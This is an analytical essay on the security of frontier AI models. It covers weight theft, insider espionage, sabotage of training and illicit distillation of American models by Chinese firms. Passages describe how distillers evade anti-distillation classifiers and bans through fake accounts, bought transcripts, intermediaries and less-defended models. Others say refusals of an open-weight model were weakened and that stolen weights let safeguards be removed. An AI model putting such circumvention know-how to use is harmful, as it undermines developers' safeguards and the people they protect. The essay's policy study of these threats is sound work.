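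Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no later case appears to have become public. In the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted, by contrast, each company had given the weights to outsiders, and someone with access passed them on.

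The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice the theft, and a company that does notice may keep quiet. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its AI designs. The company told its staff, but the public learned of the breach only from the New York Times in July 2024. According to that report, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives did not believe that a foreign government was responsible. If each theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 41 per cent chance that four thefts would all stay secret (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

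The best-documented theft for China's benefit was of designs and software, not weights. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 and later added charges of economic espionage. They said that over about a year he had copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Ding pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring.

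A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The case shows that an insider at one of the best-defended American companies could remove valuable AI secrets for months. But the files were documents, which are much smaller than weights, so limits on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him.

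American companies also have to worry about theft by each other. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A rival in the same city has plenty of chips and can hire the people who took the secrets and know how to use them, but it has more to fear from a lawsuit than a foreign state does.

Arnold relays the consultancy Gladstone AI's judgment that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important American intellectual property, including model weights and architectures. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that Gladstone found neither data centres nor laboratories secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. That finding is about vulnerability, and although Gladstone had unusual access to insiders, it has not published evidence of a specific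 theft of weights.

### Jacob Coxon's claim about Chinese spies

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked how sure he was, he said "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He had spent three years at the two companies, working on the first and largest stage of model training.

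UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, relaying the South China Morning Post, notes that Coxon offered no evidence for his claim. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports that he said people inside the companies discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke. He named no one, said he did not want a witch hunt and admitted he was no expert in security procedures. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed truly irresponsible.

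Triolo's criticism is fair, because making a confident accusation without naming a person or an incident puts every Chinese colleague under suspicion. Some coverage made this worse. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 wrote that almost 40 per cent of staff at American AI laboratories are Chinese, but it took the number from the MacroPolo survey, which was not limited to AI laboratories and did not record citizenship.

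Coxon could nonetheless be right, since his claim requires only one spy at each company. If a company had 5,000 employees and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did. If only 50 of those employees could reach the weights, the chance that at least one of the 50 was a spy would be just 2.5 per cent. Even if Coxon's number is correct, it is weak evidence of whether China can copy the weights, because that depends on how many employees can reach them.

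He also argued that a large American lead would give little advantage because China could steal the results at any time and catch up. This claim is too strong, because a stolen weight file would let China catch up only for a while. The American company would still have the methods, staff and chips to build the next model.

### What American agencies might want from Chinese laboratories

American agencies have little reason to steal a Chinese model in order to use it. A presidential directive of January 2014 forbids them to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, though it permits collection to protect national security. OpenAI would also gain little from a weaker Chinese model. When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, American officials can download and test them, as CAISI does.

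American intelligence agencies have good reasons to spy on what Chinese laboratories keep private. They would like to know how good China's unreleased models are, whether a company is adapting one for the armed forces, and how soon China might catch up with Mythos. They would also like to know where a laboratory's chips came from, which would help the US government enforce export controls. An agency can learn most of this from emails, test results and invoices without stealing the weights. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Huawei are therefore all plausible targets, whether or not they publish their models.

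Chinese officials have accused the United States of such operations, but apparently not of stealing a named laboratory's weights. In December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre said that American intelligence had attacked two Chinese technology organisations to steal trade secrets. One designed advanced materials and the other worked in smart energy and digital information. According to an AFP article in The New Indian Express, each country had accused the other in recent months of stealing AI capabilities, though it gives no example. Chinese authorities rarely publish enough technical detail for outsiders to check their accusations, and American agencies seldom comment.

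In his September 2026 article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, because such models find software flaws quickly and can help turn them into attacks. Chen thought these models threatened China's critical infrastructure. He also listed espionage and data leaks among the risks of AI, but Martin notes that he did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. If his technical assessment is right, the best American models could help American agencies break into Chinese laboratories, which have weaker models for finding the same flaws first.

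Chinese laboratories are also exposed through their use of American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could contain a hidden means of access. Nvidia denied this, and no public evidence supports the suspicion. Chinese laboratories that rent foreign data centres also rely on operators whom the United States may be able to pressure. American laboratories have a similar problem with power equipment. Time reports Gladstone's warning that China makes most of the generators, transformers and other components that data centres need, and could delay deliveries of spare parts after an attack.

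Sabotage threatens both sides more equally than theft does. A leader gains almost nothing from copying a follower's model, but it can preserve its lead by sabotaging the follower's next one. The attacker might corrupt training data, introduce subtle errors into the code or damage a data centre. Publishing weights does not protect DeepSeek from these attacks. American companies are also vulnerable. Arnold cites Gladstone's claim that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

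In the best-known case of sabotage at a Chinese AI developer, ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a model's training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said the interference had not affected its commercial models. No foreign government appears to have been involved, but an intern who can disrupt training for his own reasons could also do it for an intelligence agency.

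### Expected losses in both directions

A rough calculation can combine these factors to compare an American developer of closed models with a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. It uses development cost as a stand-in for what the model is worth. The $2 billion comes from the reports about GPT-5, and every other input is invented.

| | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
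| Value of the model | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Yearly chance of a successful theft | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the value lost in a theft | 25% | 5% |
| **Expected loss from theft** | **$50 million** | **$1 million** |
| Yearly chance of successful sabotage | 5% | 5% |
| Share of the value lost to sabotage | 20% | 20% |
| **Expected loss from sabotage** | **$20 million** | **$2 million** |
| **Total** | **$70 million** | **$3 million** |
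| **Total as a share of the model's value** | **3.5%** | **1.5%** |

The chances of success reflect the attacker's capability and the developer's exposure, and are assumed to be equal for both developers because no public evidence justifies different numbers. The share lost in a theft reflects what the thief gains and whether it can use the copy. This share is lower for the Chinese developer because an American thief would probably not compete with it, and because the weights will soon be public anyway.

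In dollars, the American developer expects to lose 50 times as much from theft as the Chinese developer, and about 23 times as much in total. Relative to the value of each developer's model, the American developer's total loss is only a little more than twice as large. The relative comparison matters because strong protection has large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget.

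If poor defences make attacks on the Chinese developer twice as likely to succeed, its total rises to $6 million, or 3 per cent of its model's value. If the chip shortage also means that a theft would cost the American developer 10 per cent of its model's value instead of 25, the American total falls to $40 million, or 2 per cent. The Chinese developer would then face the larger threat relative to its model's value, though a much smaller one in dollars. Neither total includes the harm to the public if a thief used a dangerous model in an attack. Including that harm would strengthen the case for guarding Mythos far more than the case for guarding a model that anyone can download.

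## Does copying without stealing the weights make weight security matter less?

Weight security protects less of a developer's lead when competitors can copy a model's abilities by other means, but it still matters a great deal for models that are not on sale. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, or learn the methods used to build the better model. Defending against distillation also costs developers money and loses them customers. American developers bear most of that burden because they sell access to the models that others most want to copy.

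### What distillation transfers

The developer of a weaker "student" model sends questions and tasks to a stronger "teacher" model and trains the student to produce answers like the teacher's. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale copying of this kind, which usually depends on networks of fake accounts.

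A teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also write practice tasks, grade the student's attempts and clean up training data. Anthropic claims that Z.ai used Claude for all three.

The student's developer does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or training programs, so it still has to build a base model and train it further. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba. If each produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but plenty for the later stages of training, which teach a base model to reason, write code and use tools.

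Distillation is also cheap. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, those 151 billion tokens would cost about $3.8 million, plus the cost of the prompts. A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale and may fail. A company that only wants a better commercial model might therefore prefer distillation even if it could arrange a theft.

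### What the accusers claim

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports the allegation that these companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each company targeted.

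The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to tactics they call "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for it.

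Anthropic published its own figures the same month. They are the company's attributions, and they cover periods of different lengths.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
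| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. The agencies did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, and Anthropic did not name StepFun.

The number of exchanges Anthropic alleges has grown quickly. In February it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of conducting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). It first accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The later figure for May to July is more than twice that rate. Either Alibaba's traffic increased sharply, or Anthropic found accounts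 it had missed.

An exchange with Claude does not necessarily become training data. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its traffic over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals therefore measure how much these companies used Claude, and only loosely how much they copied.

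Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check them. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on China. The agencies' advisory makes the general accusation more credible, although they may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

### China's replies and a case in the other direction

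Beijing rejects the accusations. After a White House memo on distillation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes an embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese AI.

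By October the United States had imposed sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested against both measures. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry credited Chinese progress to basic research and sustained investment. These replies do not address Anthropic's figures. Detailed answers from the accused companies are hard to find, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claims against it.

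There seems to be no formal Chinese accusation that an American company distilled a Chinese model. The closest case involves the American start-up Thinking Machines. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Tom's Hardware, it used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could have run the model on its own computers without opening an account. Tom's Hardware also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their models on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books.

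### Ideas are even harder to guard

Algorithmic insights can leak without anyone stealing a file or querying a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the best insights are often compact, widely applicable and easy to pass on, which makes them both valuable and hard to protect. For example, a change to the training process that saves a fifth of the computing power might fit into two sentences. Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy, but a leaked method helps them do more with what they have.

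The experts consulted for the study thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states, to obtain these insights through spies or weaknesses in staffing or procedures. Strong defences against hackers therefore protect the insights much less than they protect the weights.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 50 people know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 40 per cent. If only ten know it, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but the other 40 researchers can no longer use or improve the method. RAND's researchers think some of the strictest measures may be impossible without government help.

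A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In the study's example, a developer protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second. But a developer that wants to protect its insights has to start with its weights, because access to them can reveal some of the methods used to make the model. So the fact that ideas leak easily is a reason to supplement weight security rather than neglect it.

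Leaks hurt the leading developer more, for much the same reason that theft does. American developers have no equivalent of China's travel restrictions to limit leaks.

### What it costs to defend a paid service

A company cannot stop distillation by locking up its weights, because the distiller uses the service in much the same way as a customer. Anthropic's defences work on the service itself:

- It looks for unusual patterns of use and tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them.
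- Automated classifiers block requests that seem designed to extract the model's abilities.
- Claude provides a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text.
- Suspicious users have to verify their identity or lose access.

In October 2026 Anthropic claimed that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning text because of its new measures. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent. No outside test of these figures appears to have been published.

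Even if the claim is accurate, the ability gained by copying may have fallen by much less. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. A 90 per cent fall in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the 16 million that Anthropic considered an industrial-scale attack in February, and a 99 per cent fall would leave 1.5 million.

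Some routes are also beyond a company's control. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says Z.ai gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's well-defended Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A developer that defends itself well may only send distillers to a competitor, so the American lead depends partly on whichever strong model has the weakest defences. According to ASIS International, a congressional committee found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls.

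Honest customers bear some of the burden. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. If 0.1 per cent of honest users set off false alarms, a service with ten million of them could wrongly flag 10,000. Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning may also find its mistakes harder to diagnose.

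Refusing customers is more expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership or control, wherever they were based. It expected this to reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic gave legal, regulatory and security reasons, including possible military use, so distillation accounts for only part of that loss. Within hours Z.ai, then called Zhipu, offered Claude's customers tools for switching to its own model, so the restriction may also have brought a Chinese competitor new sales.

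A developer that publishes its weights hardly needs such defences, because anyone can download the model and generate as much training material as their chips allow. ByteDance could need them for its closed models, but a company with better models has less to learn from ByteDance's. In practice, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI bear most of the cost.

The American government can take on a small part of the burden of preventing distillation. The White House said it would share information about distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer. This costs taxpayers little. An article in Just Security proposes that Washington go further and use its existing legal powers in escalating steps against Chinese companies that distil American models. Penalties could deter distillers without making American customers prove who they are.

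### What a thief with the weights gets

Distillation and weight theft both copy capability, but they produce different things.

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The original model, exactly | A different model that imitates some of its abilities |
| Further needs | Chips to run it | A base model, and chips and engineers to train it |
| Models within reach | Any that the developer stores | Those the distiller can question, or whose conversations it can buy |
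| Developer's view of later use | None | Some, while the distiller uses the service |
| Developer's safeguards | The thief can remove them | They do not carry over |

Access to unreleased models may be the most important difference between distillation and weight theft. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A company can block distillation almost completely by keeping a model off the market, but it loses the sales. Keeping the model off the market does not stop an intruder or a corrupt employee from copying the weights, so server security and staff trustworthiness matter more for such a model than for any model on sale.

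A competitor that stole the weights would also get everything that distillation offers. It could use its own copy of the teacher model to produce unlimited training material, including the complete reasoning that Anthropic now hides, without needing an account that could be banned.

Another advantage of a stolen copy is that the developer cannot monitor its use. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude, revealing to Anthropic, an American company, information that Beijing would want to keep secret. Anthropic describes one user, probably connected with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance records of a person's movements, believing that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing them. In another case, an engineer at a large state-owned company exposed working passwords.

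Distilled and stolen models differ less in their safeguards than it might seem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, and that the model kept most of its normal abilities. Someone who stole Mythos's weights could presumably weaken its refusals in the same way.

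### How much distillation has helped Chinese models

No independent study appears to have measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, and public claims vary widely. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called distillation part of the reason for their rapid progress, according to Just Security. Mahmood went further in testimony to a House committee, saying that it lets Chinese companies create near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

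The White House, by contrast, argued in its April memo that distilled models only appear to match American ones, and only on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost (covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). This implies that the copies are worse at other work.

One small test suggests otherwise. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, on a private set of ten exercises in breaking into computer systems. Z.ai could not have trained on those exercises, but ten is too few to establish a general lead. If the result holds, Z.ai must have added something of its own, since imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the one it copies.

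In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic had not seen anyone distil Mythos, so Z.ai apparently came close to matching it on this benchmark without distilling it. Distillation from other American models may have helped, as may Z.ai's own practice environments, but the test cannot separate their effects.

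A better study would train the same base model twice, once with the harvested exchanges and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic did related research and reported "significant uplift", but published no figure. The accused companies could run the exact experiment, but they have strong reasons not to publish the results.

### How much lead the weights still protect

If distillation helps Chinese developers at all, it reduces what they would gain from stealing weights. Suppose they would be eight months behind without distillation and are six months behind with it. Under the earlier measure, the thief's gain is half the square of the gap, so a stolen model would be worth 32 units without distillation and 18 with it. Distillation would have removed about 44 per cent of the gain from theft, and the same share of what weight security protects.

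The estimates that put Chinese models four to seven months behind already include the effect of distillation, because they measure the models with any gains from it. It would be a mistake to subtract more from that gap for distillation and conclude that the weights protect almost nothing.

Preventing distillation would make the weights more valuable to steal again, because a Chinese company could no longer learn from Claude's answers. If Anthropic's new defences pushed the gap in this example back to eight months, the gain from stealing a model would rise from 18 units to 32. A developer that blocks distillation may therefore also have to improve the security of its servers.

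The calculation changes most for a model that the developer uses only internally. If that model is four months ahead of the one on sale, the same follower is ten months behind it, and a stolen copy would be worth 50 units. Distilling the public model would not give the follower those extra four months.
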